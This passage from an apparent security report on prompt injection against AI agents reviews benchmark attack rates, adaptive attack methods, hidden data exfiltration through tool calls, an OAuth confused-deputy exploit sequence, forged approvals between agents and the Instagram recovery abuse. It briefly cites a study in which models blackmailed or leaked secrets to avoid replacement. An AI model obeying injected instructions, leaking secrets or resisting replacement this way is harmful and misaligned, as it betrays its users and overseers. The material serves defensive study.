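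AI developers have made similar concessions. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. No detector catches every attempt, which Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* gives as a reason for having fixed rules outside the model.

### Training models to rank instructions

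Training has made these attacks fail far more often, which is the best reply to the NCSC. If a model follows a stranger's instruction rarely enough, people may not care much that its architecture has no boundary.

The main method is to teach the model an *instruction hierarchy*, a ranking of sources that determines which instruction to follow when two conflict. Wallace and colleagues were the first to train a model this way, in 2024, according to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026). They used three levels, wrote artificial examples of conflicts between them, and trained GPT-3.5 to follow the higher-ranking instruction. The 2026 paper extends this to five levels and treats violations near the top as worse than those near the bottom.

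*IH-Benchmark* (2026) lists several other methods. Some researchers train models to ignore any instruction that appears inside data. Others use "instructional segment embeddings", which attach a signal about the source to each token's internal representation. This signal is better than a label in the text because an outsider can't forge it by typing, but the model still has to learn what to do with it. Similarly, *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) notes that special separators work only if the model follows them, which an untrained model may not do.

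*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) distinguishes three ways a trained model can fail: it overlooks a relevant instruction, it notices the conflicting instructions but ranks them wrongly, or it reasons correctly and then gives an answer that breaks the rule anyway. The last kind of failure makes reading a model's reasoning a less reliable way to check its behavior.

Large developers now also use *adversarial training*, in which an automated attacker looks for injections that work and the model learns to resist them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in tests with the company's attacker, GPT-Red, resistance to indirect injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so attacks succeeded about one-eighteenth as often. Resistance to direct attacks, in which a user tries to override higher-ranking instructions, reached 99.99%. OpenAI also used the GPT-Red approach to train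 the model, so the test probably resembles the training.

### How well current models resist

Most of the figures that allow any comparison come from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models and runs public competitions to attack them. Its benchmark for indirect prompt injection estimates the chance that at least one of a given number of attacks succeeds. The table shows results from July 2026 onwards, with one test of small models that researchers had hardened themselves.

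| Model | Who reported the result | Attempts | Attack success | Did attackers adapt to the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan, late 2026 | 15 | 2.3% | No, attacks from competitions |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Gray Swan, late 2026 | 15 | 2.5% | No, as above |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan, late 2026 | 15 | 94.3% | No, as above |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, September 2026 | 15 | 8.5% | No, 1,810 attacks collected by April |
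| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic, July 2026 | 1 | 0.2% | No, Gray Swan's benchmark |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic, July 2026 | 15 | 2.0% | No, Gray Swan's benchmark |
| Small models trained with PIPETTE | University researchers, November 2026 | about 250 | up to 10% of 40 known weak spots | Yes |

The newest figures are from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. Gray Swan keeps the test questions private so that developers can't train on them. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Anthropic's models came close behind the two Gemini models and that models with published weights generally did worse. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* describes the fifteen attempts as fifteen different attacks. Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself, though it also does testing with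 the developers it evaluates.

OpenAI and Anthropic published different results for the same older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after 15 attempts. OpenAI reports 27.0%, while Anthropic reports 20.0% in a passage quoted by Schneier (2026) in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. The two companies may have used different editions of the benchmark or different settings, so the table does not establish that Claude Opus 5 is four times as resistant as GPT-6 Astra. Comparisons within one company's report are safer, and both reports show a clear improvement, from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5 and from 27.0% for Sol to 8.5% for Astra.

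In the most impressive single result, reported by The Decoder, no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios. That rules out a high failure rate, but a low one is still possible. If 2% of all such scenarios were breakable, a random set of 129 would contain no breakable one about 7% of the time.

Progress may not be steady either. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying it changed how two newer models refuse high-risk requests after seeing "regressions in jailbreak resistance". This shows that a newer model can lose some of its predecessor's resistance, but it isn't evidence about indirect injection, because a *jailbreak* is a user's attempt to get around the developer's rules.

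The last column of the table matters most for interpreting the rest. The testers used existing attacks on all the large models. The attacks behind OpenAI's figure came from competitions held by April 2026, and Astra came out in September, so they were not written for Astra. A real attacker can see which attacks fail and revise them.

### What happens when attackers adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, adapting their methods to each one. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of the defences were against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection, and the original papers for most of them reported attack success rates near zero.

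Their automated attacks repeatedly propose attack texts, score how close each comes to success, and use the promising ones to produce the next batch. In one version, a language model suggests changes to the best texts so far. In another, the attacking model itself learns from the scores. The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 human participants. They gave attackers plenty of computing power because they were testing whether a defence could withstand a determined attacker, not how much effort the attack took.

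For most of the 12 defences, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. The results for prompt injection cover every approach that David C describes as adding a distinction the model lacks:

- Spotlighting marks the difference between trusted and untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Standard attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, and the adaptive attack more than 95% of the time.
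- StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model to resist injections. The attack on StruQ succeeded in every case tested. MetaSecAlign had reported a success rate of 2% on a standard set of attacks, and the adaptive attack reached 96%.
- Four detectors screen text for injections. Attacks got past three of them more than 90% of the time and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time.
- MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's real request and looks for tool calls that occur in both runs. The attack succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of MELON and 95% of the time with it.

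Many successful attack texts contained nothing obviously malicious. One common method was to present the attacker's task as a necessary step in the user's task, which gets around any defence that only reminds the model what the user wanted. Attacks on the trained models mostly imitated system-level instructions, which fits the idea that models judge a speaker partly by the form of the text. On a selected subset of the tests, the human participants collectively succeeded on every test, while the automated search succeeded on 69%.

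These results show that a low attack success rate against a fixed set of attacks is poor evidence of a low rate against an attacker who adapts, since MetaSecAlign had looked about as good on its original test as the best models in the table do now. They don't refute the 2026 figures, because Nasr and colleagues tested older models and gave their attackers advantages that a stranger sending an email usually lacks, such as a detector's confidence score after each attempt. Nasr and colleagues also say that their success rates aren't necessarily comparable from one defence to another.

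Their explanation for why the trained defences failed also suggests how to improve the training. In image recognition research, models trained against a fixed set of attacks quickly failed when attackers adapted. Models became meaningfully more robust only when researchers generated new attacks against the model throughout its training. OpenAI's work with GPT-Red is a step towards this kind of training.

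Attacks generated to train a model also have to differ from each other, according to a study described in Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026). Researchers from Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH ran two automated attackers against a small model, then retrained the model separately on each attacker's successful attacks. One attacker had found 7,132 and the other 4,282. In the worst case, new attacks hijacked the model trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks, and the model trained on the smaller one in 11. The researchers think this is at least partly because attackers keep rewording a trick once it works, so a large collection may contain few distinct ideas.

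Their own system, PIPETTE, rewards the attacker for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request. After this training, standard attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who could rewrite their text for about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks. The researchers had chosen those tasks because simple attacks worked on them before the training, so adaptation explains only part of the difference. Even so, 10% is far below the rates Nasr and colleagues reached, and the agent did not become less useful. One of the hardened models completed 64.95% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 61.86% before. On this evidence, training can produce real resistance to adaptive attacks, but it hasn't yet produced anything like the guarantee of a parameterised query.

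### Leaks that do not appear in the answer

When an attack on an agent succeeds, the user may have no way of noticing. In *Silent Egress*, Lan and colleagues at eBay tested this with an agent that automatically fetches any web page a user mentions and runs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download. The user always asked the agent to summarise a page. The researchers put a secret, such as an access key, into the model's context and hid in the page instructions to send the secret to a server they controlled.

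They varied where in the page the instructions stood (four places), whether the agent reached the page directly or through redirects, and whether it was to send the secret whole or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times. The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs (88.1%), and in none of 120 further runs with harmless pages.

In 95% of the successful attacks, the answer shown to the user gave no sign of the leak. The user received the summary they had asked for, but the agent had sent the secret in a tool call while producing it.

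When the instructions were to send the secret whole, the attack succeeded in 97% to 100% of runs, depending on the combination. Sending it in pieces lowered this to between 60% and 90%, probably because the small model sometimes lost track of a more complicated task. (The paper also reports how often secret material appeared in the first request and in the first three requests. For secrets sent in pieces, the second figure is lower than the first, which is impossible under the paper's own definition, so it is better to ignore that comparison.)

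The researchers then tried several defences on the version of the attack that had always worked, with 30 runs for each:

- A system prompt telling the model never to follow instructions from web content reduced leaks from 100% to 67%.
- Tags around the web content, with a note that everything inside them was untrusted data, made no difference.
- The system prompt and the tags together reduced leaks to 57%.
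- A rule outside the model that allowed requests only to approved addresses stopped every leak, although the model tried to send the secret in every run.

The last result shows the difference between a tendency and an enforced boundary. The model was as confused as before, but the data stayed where it was. The attacker's server was not on the approved list, but EchoLeak showed how an attacker can get around such a list by going through an approved service.

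The 88% figure is weak evidence about the best commercial agents, because the researchers tested one small model and intentionally favoured the attacker, with a minimal system prompt and the secret in plain view. They suggest that stronger models might do even worse, because models that follow instructions better may also follow injected ones better. The results for Opus 5 and Astra suggest the opposite, at least for models whose developers train them against injection, while the 94.3% for Nemotron shows that some recent models remain very easy to steer. The finding about the visible answer is more likely to apply to other agents, because any agent can make a tool call and then write an ordinary reply.

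### A small failure rate and many attempts

An attacker who can send one email can usually send many. Let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds and n the number of attempts. If the attempts are independent, so that the result of one doesn't affect the chances of another, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

In Gray Swan's benchmark, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 0.5% of the time. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%. At the 0.2% rate reported for Opus 5, it is about 33%.

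Published results suggest that the assumption of independent attempts is often wrong. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for Opus 4.5 of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after 10 and 63% after 100. If attempts were independent, the rate would be 38% after 10, which is fairly close, but 99% after 100. VentureBeat reports a similar gap for Claude Opus 4.6 as an agent operating a graphical interface without extra safeguards. The success rate was 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200, when independent attempts would have brought it to practically 100%. The likely reason is that an attack succeeds within a few attempts in some situations, while in others every attempt fails, so calculating from the average success rate overstates what repetition achieves.

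Adaptation has the opposite effect. An attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on the hundredth attempt than on the first, so a p measured with prewritten attacks understates the danger. Whether an attacker can learn depends on how much they can see of the results. In EchoLeak, for example, the attacker would have received data if the email worked and nothing if it didn't.

Two hundred attempts with a 0.5% chance each produce one success on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. If someone sends the same email to 200 companies that all use the same model, the results may be closely linked. Most such emails would then fail at every company, and an occasional one would work at many of them.

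## Where the authorisation check goes missing in agent systems

If some attacks will always get past the model, the damage depends on the systems that receive its tool calls. Those systems could refuse a call that the person behind it isn't authorised to make. In many agent systems they don't, because the call arrives without any record of who that person is or where the values in the call came from.

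### Following one refund

Suppose an online shop has a support agent that can issue refunds. A customer called Maria logs in and asks for her money back for a broken lamp. The model reads her message and the order record, then produces a call to the refund tool with an amount and an account number. The software around the model passes the call to the tool, and the tool records the refund in the shop's payment database. In a simple version of this system, the checks look like this:

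| Step | What the receiving side checks | What it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Maria to the agent | Maria's login | Nothing is missing yet |
| Model to the surrounding software | That the tool exists and the values have the right format | Whether the account number came from Maria or from other text the model read |
| Software to the refund tool | The agent's credential | Which customer the agent is working for |
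| Refund tool to the database | The tool's database account | Which agent made the call, and for which customer |

All four checks can pass even when the refund goes to a stranger. Suppose the order record includes a delivery message in which an attacker has written a different account number for refunds. The model may copy that number into the call. Maria is still logged in, the number has the right format and both credentials are valid, so the refund goes through.

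The shop identified Maria at the first step but didn't pass her identity on. If her identity reached the database, the database could at least check that the order was hers. Whether it reaches the database depends mostly on whose credentials the agent uses.

### Whose credentials the agent uses

The simplest choice is a *shared service account*, a single account with access to everything any of the agent's users might need. Developers set it up once, and the agent can keep working when no user is logged in. But the agent uses the same account to query the database whether it is working for Maria or for somebody else. If another customer asks for the details of Maria's order, only the model's judgement or a check in the tool can stop the request, as in Quarkslab's medical assistant.

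The agent can instead present the user's own token. The database then applies the user's permissions, so the agent cannot fetch anything for Maria that she couldn't fetch herself. This stops the underprivileged-user form of the problem but not the outsider form, as EchoLeak showed. The database's log will also attribute the agent's actions to the user.

Borrowed tokens cause further trouble when they pass through several services. A token normally has an *audience*, the service it is meant for. In *token passthrough*, a tool server accepts a token without checking its audience and forwards it unchanged to the next service. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) forbids this, and its developer guidance, *Security Best Practices*, explains why. If several services accept the same token, an attacker who breaks into one can use the tokens found there on the others. The next service may also treat the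 token as checked when the tool server has only forwarded it. *MCP authorization patterns*, a guide from the authorisation software vendor AuthZed, adds that forwarding the user's token hides the real caller.

The Model Context Protocol's current *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a tool server to reject any token that wasn't issued for it. If the server calls another service, it must use a separate token from that service's authorisation system. These rules prevent a token from being used at a service it wasn't issued for, but they don't specify whose permissions the second token carries. A server could follow them and still use one shared account for all its users at the second service.

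An agent can also have an identity of its own and specify in each request which user it is acting for. The receiving system can then require both of them to have permission. In the notation that Siu and colleagues use, where R is the set of permitted pairs, it allows a request only if

(user, target) ∈ R and (agent, target) ∈ R

The agent can access only what its user may access, and it doesn't get all of the user's rights. If the shop never allows its agent to change delivery addresses, an injected instruction to change Maria's address fails, even though Maria could change it herself.

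A refund to a stranger's account could still pass. Maria is allowed to request a refund on her order and the agent is allowed to issue one, so both pairs are in R, and the system treats the stranger's account number as coming from Maria. To catch this, the system has to check the account number as well as Maria's and the agent's permissions.

This arrangement also takes more work, because every service along the way has to pass on both identities in a form the next service can verify. Standards exist for exchanging a token for one that carries both identities in this way. But *OAuth in MCP* (tianpan.co, May 2026), a post on a personal blog, pointed to an open request for MCP to support such exchanges explicitly and described companies as improvising in the meantime.

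The same check can be missing inside a single tool server. MCP doesn't keep sessions, so a server that needs to keep a shopping cart between calls gives the agent an identifier for it, called a *state handle*. The agent sends the handle back as an ordinary value in its next tool call. If an attacker obtains or guesses another user's handle and puts it in a call, a server that doesn't check who owns the cart will open it.

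A state handle is ordinary text that anyone can write, unlike one of Hardy's capabilities, and it passes through a model's context, where it can leak. Under the Model Context Protocol guidance, servers should therefore not treat possession of a handle as proof of identity. They should store each handle with the user's identity, taken from the verified token, and reject it when anyone else presents it.

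### The confused deputy in the MCP guidance

In the attack that the guidance calls "confused deputy", the deputy is an *MCP proxy server*, a program that lets agents use another company's service, such as an online calendar. Nobody misleads a model in this attack. The user works with a *client*, the application that contains the agent, and the client reaches the calendar through the proxy.

The calendar company knows the proxy by one fixed identifier, whichever client is using it. The proxy, for its part, lets new clients register themselves automatically. When a user first connects her calendar, the calendar company asks her to approve the proxy and stores a cookie in her browser so that it doesn't have to ask again. An attacker can exploit this as follows:

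1. The attacker registers a client with the proxy and gives an address they control as the place to return to after sign-in.
2. The attacker sends the user a link that starts a sign-in for this client.
3. The user clicks the link, and the proxy forwards the request to the calendar company under its usual identifier.
4. The calendar company finds the cookie and skips the approval screen.
5. An authorisation code, which a client can exchange for a token, goes to the attacker's address.
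6. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and uses the calendar through the proxy as that user.

The user had approved the proxy while using one client, and the attacker used that approval for another client. The calendar company couldn't tell the two clients apart because both requests carried the proxy's identifier. AWS had the same problem with Example Corp, which used one account to work for many customers.

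The proxy has to fix this, since only the proxy can identify which client is making the request. It must get the user's consent separately for each client before it forwards anything, and keep a list of the clients each user has approved. The consent page must show the client's name, the permissions it requests and the address that will receive the token. The proxy must also refuse a return address that differs in any way from the registered one. The protocol version of 28 July 2026 deprecates the automatic registration that the attack relies on, but proxies that still support it remain exposed.

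These protections control which clients may use the calendar, but not what an approved client does there. If a stranger's invitation leads an approved agent to delete the user's appointments, these protections have all worked as designed.

### A well-formed account number is not an authorised one

*Tool exposure* is the choice of which tools an agent may call. The shop might give its agent the refund tool and withhold the tool that deletes customer accounts. This limits the damage an attacker can do, but the choice is the same for every call, so it can't block a refund to a thief while allowing one to Maria.

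The software around the model usually also checks the values against a *schema*, which describes the format the tool expects. The schema might require the amount to be a number and the account to be text, so both Maria's account number and the thief's would pass. A separate check, *per-call authorisation*, determines whether this principal is allowed to make this call with these values now. It must happen outside the model, because the model may have taken the values from the attacker.

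Most developers build the software around a model on a framework, and its defaults determine what happens if they add no checks of their own. Mellafe Zuvic's *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (June 2026) audits three such products: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. (His term "capability gating" means tool exposure and is unrelated to capabilities in Hardy's sense.) He read fixed versions of their public source code so that others can repeat the audit. For each product, he looked for anything that checks the actual values in a tool call against a policy before the tool acts, and blocks the call unless the policy allows it.

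- LangChain and LangGraph look up the tool that the model named, usually check the format of the values, and run the tool. Developers can attach functions that observe the call, but these don't provide a dependable veto. Developers can also add a step in which a person approves calls, but it is not there by default.
- LlamaIndex looks up the tool's name and passes the model's values to the tool. If the model names a tool that doesn't exist, the framework reports this to the model and does not treat it as a security event.
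- The Stripe Agent Toolkit connects agents to the payment company Stripe. A developer can restrict which kinds of action the agent may take and give it a key with limited rights. Within those limits, the toolkit forwards whatever amount, currency and customer the model supplies.

All three products therefore offer tool exposure, and none of them offers per-call authorisation by default. Mellafe Zuvic doesn't call this a vulnerability in the products, and he is right not to. A framework's makers can't know which bank accounts a particular shop trusts, so the shop has to supply that information. The danger is that a developer who has chosen the tools and written the schemas may think the job is done. (He could not inspect the code that Stripe runs on its own servers, which may contain further checks.)

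To show the consequence, he connected LangChain to an imitation of a merchant's payment system. He wrote the model's output himself instead of attacking a live model. The output was a call to change the merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain ran the call and the account changed. He then sent the same call through ScopeGate, his own checker between the model and the tools, which refused it because the new account wasn't on the merchant's list of verified accounts. In a similar test, LlamaIndex also ran such a call. Because the output was fixed in advance, the demonstration shows what the framework does with a bad call but not how often a model would make one.

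ScopeGate decides with ordinary code and no language model. It refuses a call if any of these checks fails, or if an error occurs while it is checking:

1. The policy lists the tool.
2. Each restricted value, such as an account or a web address, is on the list of permitted values.
3. Any payment is a finite amount between zero and a fixed ceiling.
4. Where a repeated call could do harm, the request comes with a trusted identifier that prevents the system from carrying it out twice.

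The operator has to set the policy, and the model must not be able to change it. If the model could add accounts to the verified list, an attacker who can change the account in the call could change the list too.

Mellafe Zuvic tried 48 prepared ways of getting an unauthorised call past the checker, including invisible characters, look-alike letters and misspelled tool names. None worked on the version he published. An earlier prototype had let through one in which the amount was "NaN", a value that computers use for "not a number". A test of whether NaN is above a ceiling always comes out false, so the prototype didn't block the call.

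He also had a language model attack ScopeGate 40 times and told the model the reason for each refusal. ScopeGate refused all 29 unauthorised calls the model produced. Of the other attempts, nine were malformed and two were harmless calls that ScopeGate allowed. In a separate test, ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls.

He wrote both the checker and the 48 tests, and nobody would expect a respelled account number to match an exact list. The results are good evidence that the code works as he designed it, but they don't help a company write the list, which is often the harder part.

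For a merchant's payout account, the list has one entry, and any other account is wrong. But a shop with 100,000 customers may have 100,000 valid refund destinations. If they are all on one list, ScopeGate will let the agent refund Maria's lamp to another customer. The published procedure doesn't check which customer the agent is serving, although Mellafe Zuvic's definition of per-call authorisation includes the principal. To prevent this, the shop would have to load a separate list for each customer's conversation, or have the tool look up Maria's account from her login.

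### How often models attempt the call

Mellafe Zuvic also reports how often models attempt unauthorised calls when an attacker's text presents the dangerous action as a necessary part of the user's task. The average attempt rate was 0.603 for the 12 cheaper models and 0.189 for the 15 flagships. GPT-4o mini attempted the unauthorised action in every trial, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in none.

The wording of the attack made a large difference in some models. Mistral Large attempted the action in 2.7% of trials when the instruction was crude, and in 45.9% when it looked like part of the task. Nasr and colleagues also found disguised instructions effective against published defences. But Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, attempted the action less often when the instruction was disguised than when it was crude in the Spanish test.

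The study doesn't establish that the missing check matters most in systems with the weakest models, though this is plausible if companies use cheap models for high-volume work such as customer support. Mellafe Zuvic grouped the models by cost and has no data on which ones companies use. He gives no paired confidence intervals for the comparison between the groups, and both contain models with high rates, so the factor of three could depend heavily on which models he included. All the scenarios come from one independent author, and each is a single exchange. The rates count attempts, not successful thefts, because the test environment blocked every harmful action.

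### When one agent vouches for another

Some companies divide a task among several agents. One reads outside material, another reviews the proposed action, and a third carries it out. The agent that acts needs the most authority, and it may accept the reviewer's approval without verifying it. A low-privilege agent that can produce a convincing approval can then use the acting agent's authority. Like the account number in Maria's refund, the approval is text that looks the same whether genuine or forged.

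*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) tested two such attacks on a chain of agents. A Researcher read and summarised documents, a Validator approved or rejected the task, and an Executor could change a database of old company emails. The agents received 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, and the Researcher and Validator used the same Gemma model.

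In one attack, the team replaced the Validator with a program that forged an approval for every task. With no further checks in place, the Executor carried out 100% of the unsafe tasks. This result follows from the design of the test, because no model had a chance to refuse. The test shows that an Executor that trusts approvals will carry out unsafe tasks once an attacker controls the Validator, but it doesn't measure how easily an attacker could gain that control.

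In the other attack, which was closer to indirect prompt injection, the Researcher read a document falsely claiming that another agent had already approved the task. Even with no other protection, this never led to an unsafe action, because the Validator rejected every unsafe task. But the Validator also rejected about half of the safe tasks, apparently because the forged claim made the whole request look suspicious. An attacker could use this to block legitimate work.

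The researchers then added another model call to remove such claims before they reached the Validator. Wrongful rejections fell from 49% to 7% of the safe tasks. But the Validator now approved about 4% of the unsafe tasks, and only the Executor's checks stopped those.

The Executor required a signed, single-use token for each task and checked a separate policy to see whether the action was permitted. The researchers assumed that the attacker had stolen the signing key, then ran the forged-approval attack against each check alone. The policy check stopped every unsafe action, but the token check stopped none because the attacker could sign the forged approvals. A valid signature shows that someone with the key issued the approval, not that the action is permitted. Signatures should still help against an attacker without the key, but the researchers did not test that.

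Their first policy copied the answers used to score the test, so it could hardly fail. A second policy, which they wrote by hand without those answers, gave the same protection. This second policy considers only the action and the data the action would touch. That was enough for these 60 tasks, which the same team had written, but it wouldn't be enough for the refund, where the same action can be right for one customer and wrong for another.

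### The Instagram account recoveries

Thousands of people lost their Instagram accounts in the spring of 2026 because a check of this kind was missing. Meta, which owns Instagram, had introduced an AI support assistant in March. According to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, the first press report of the attacks, Meta announced that the assistant could reset passwords. The company had a real problem to solve, because users who lost their accounts could rarely reach a person.

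Krebs on Security (2026) describes the method from a video that the hackers published. The attacker used a VPN to make the connection appear to come from near the account owner's home, started a password reset, then opened a chat with the assistant and asked it to link the account to a new email address. A one-time code went to that address, which let the attacker set a new password without the old one or access to the owner's email. TechCrunch verified that the code arrived in the hacker's mailbox, according to Dagens PS's *Hackare fick Metas egen AI att lämna ut Instagramkonton*.

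The attacks probably went on for more than six weeks. Meta gave 17 April as the start date in a filing in the US state of Maine, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta's AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* (2026). Meta discovered the flaw on 31 May, the day instructions spread through several Telegram channels. By then, intruders had posted pro-Iranian messages on the Obama White House's old account and a senior US Space Force member's account. Others took short usernames, which sell for high prices.

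Meta told the authorities in Maine that the attack had affected up to 20,225 people. SecurityWeek explains that the true number may be lower, because the accounts' real owners may have requested some of the resets that Meta counted. Isaac and Tan (2026), in *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked*, report higher figures from Meta's internal documents: roughly 34,000 accounts affected, of which 20,000 were breached and more than 3,500 lost their usernames. They don't explain the gap between the number affected and the number breached. Accounts whose passwords changed but which the attackers could not enter would explain at least part of it.

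*Two-factor authentication* would have kept the attackers out. It requires a second proof at login, such as a code sent to the owner's phone, so a new password is not enough. The attackers said their method failed against accounts that used it. Neither the assistant nor the system that sent the reset codes could waive this check.

### A tricked chatbot or a broken check

Most press reports describe a chatbot that hackers talked into helping them. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, from this week in security, describes hackers who repeatedly "tricked" it. Security experts link the case to prompt injection in *How the Sephora Instagram hack exposed Meta's AI weakness*, a Reuters report in Inside Retail. A researcher quoted by Krebs on Security compares the chatbot to human support staff, whom fraudsters have long persuaded to hand over other people's accounts.

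Meta disputes this in its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general. The company says the tool "functioned as intended" and blames a bug in a separate code path, which failed to compare the email address in the request with the one on the account. The system therefore sent a password reset link to an unknown address that it should have rejected.

Training Meta's assistant to be harder to fool would have made it turn away more locked-out owners as well as more thieves. Both can send it exactly the same message, and the VPN removed one of the few clues that might have distinguished them. This fix would make sense if the failure were a wrong decision by the model to link the new address, as the press reported it. "Prompt injection" is also an odd name for what the published accounts describe. The attackers made a false claim to a service whose job was to act on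 such claims, without hiding or overriding any instructions.

On Meta's reading, the model's judgement made no difference, because anyone who got an unknown address into that code path would have received a reset link. An ordinary web form connected to it would have been just as dangerous. The design is still open to criticism even if the model wasn't at fault. If the tool worked as intended, then Meta intended it to accept an address from someone whose identity nobody had established, and relied on a single check elsewhere to stop thieves. When that check failed, there was no other check between the chat and the outgoing email.

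Meta's account of the mechanism is the better supported of the two. It is specific, Meta gave it to state authorities, and the fix Meta promised is a proper comparison of email addresses. The videos show only the chat, which would look the same whether the model was fooled or a check behind it was missing. However, Meta has an obvious interest in defending its AI products, and no outside investigator has published a confirmation.

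The two readings differ over whether the deputy was the chatbot or the recovery code behind it, but on both, this is a confused deputy problem in its underprivileged-user form. Meta's system had legitimate authority to reset passwords, and it gave the attackers access to the accounts they named without checking whether they had any right to them. On either reading, software outside the model should have compared the new address with the account's record, which Meta already had, before sending anything.

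A strict comparison also rejects owners who can no longer open the registered mailbox, and they are among the people who most need account recovery. They have to prove their identity in some other way, and a message to a chatbot can't serve as proof. Meta disabled the tool on the day it found the flaw and promised to repair the check before bringing it back. Dagens PS has since reported that the same function is due to reach more countries.

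## How a misused agent compares with a human insider

Even if nothing blocks a harmful call, somebody may notice it. Companies already watch for this kind of misuse by people. An employee who copies customer records for a competitor is often allowed to open them, so access rules help little and security teams look for unusual behaviour instead. Several security vendors now advise companies to monitor AI agents the same way. How well that works depends on which kind of human insider a misused agent resembles, and such an agent doesn't much resemble the disgruntled employee, the kind researchers know best.

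### Who counts as an insider

An *insider* is someone with authorised access to an organisation's systems who could harm it, deliberately or not. Gardner, Horneman and colleagues (2021) use almost the same definition in *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk*, but also include people whose access has ended. They work at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, whose CERT repository holds records of more than 3,000 insider incidents.

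*Defining Insider Threats*, a page from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), covers anyone who does harm "wittingly or unwittingly". Unintentional insiders are either negligent, such as people who ignore a rule they know, or accidental, such as people who mistype an email address. Intentional insiders act for personal benefit or out of grievance. CISA also lists insiders who collude with an outsider, and third parties such as contractors.

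CISA has no separate category for employees whom an attacker has deceived. It counts someone who opens an infected attachment as an accidental insider, along with someone who mistypes an email address. TechTarget's *Agentic AI's role in amplifying and creating insider risks* cites a Ponemon report that gives deception more prominence, attributing 53% of insider events to negligence or error, 27% to malice and 20% to "compromised or manipulated users". That last group may include people who were not deceived but had their passwords stolen.

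Both definitions refer to people. CISA revised its longer guide to insider threats on 9 September 2026 and added material on AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*. The new material concerns the use of AI to deceive employees, SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) reports. It doesn't cover agents as insiders, but Rex Booth, security chief at the identity-software company SailPoint, told SecureWorld that the category now includes them.

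"AI insider" can also mean an agent that pursues harmful goals of its own. In its 2025 study of agentic misalignment, Anthropic placed 16 models in fictional companies and found that models from every developer sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets when they had no other way to avoid replacement or reach their goals. A confused deputy needs no harmful goals of its own, because the attacker supplies the aim. A hijacking also involves text written by an outsider, which investigators can look for, whereas an agent pursuing its own goals may have read nothing unusual.

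Articles for security professionals often move from one meaning to the other without saying so. TechRadar's *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it* is an opinion piece by the chief marketing officer of Mimecast, an email-security company. It opens with the Hugging Face break-in, in which no outsider steered the agents, and later turns to prompt injection.

### How security teams look for insiders

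Insider detection starts with records from many systems. Gardner and colleagues list technical sources, such as logins, file access, email, printing, removable drives and remote connections. They also list nontechnical sources, including disciplinary records, performance reviews, travel reports and anonymous tips.

An event often means little by itself. In one case, an employee disabled her antivirus software, installed malware, broke into her supervisor's computer and planted destructive code on a critical server. Her employer treated these as isolated events and responded to none of them. Software that linked the four events could have raised an urgent alert.

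To find misuse that breaks no rule, security teams build a *baseline*, a model of an account's normal behaviour, and flag deviations from it. They have to choose what to record and for how long. If the period is too short, a sales peak or a large backup can make the baseline too high. A longer period is more likely to include misconduct, which then becomes part of the baseline. Even a short period can include misconduct if somebody is already stealing data when recording begins.

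Comparing an employee with peers, who may share a job title or department, can reveal unusual behaviour that a comparison with the employee's own history would miss. In one case from the guide, a senior financial analyst went to the office every Sunday and copied 20,000 mortgage applicants' records to a flash drive, taking more than two million over two years. His employer noticed the Sunday visits but thought he was hardworking. The downloads would probably have become part of a baseline built on his own behaviour within a few months, but a comparison with other analysts should have made them stand out.

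Security teams also consider an employee's circumstances at work. A large download is more suspicious if the employee resigned the day before. In the CERT repository, the most common stressors are termination (375 incidents), resignation (245) and a change of position (55).

These counts come from a repository of cases that ended in a conviction or a finding of liability, so they include few employees who never realised that they were helping an attacker. They also leave out people who resigned and took nothing, so an employer can't use them to estimate how likely a departing colleague is to steal.

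### Why most alerts are false

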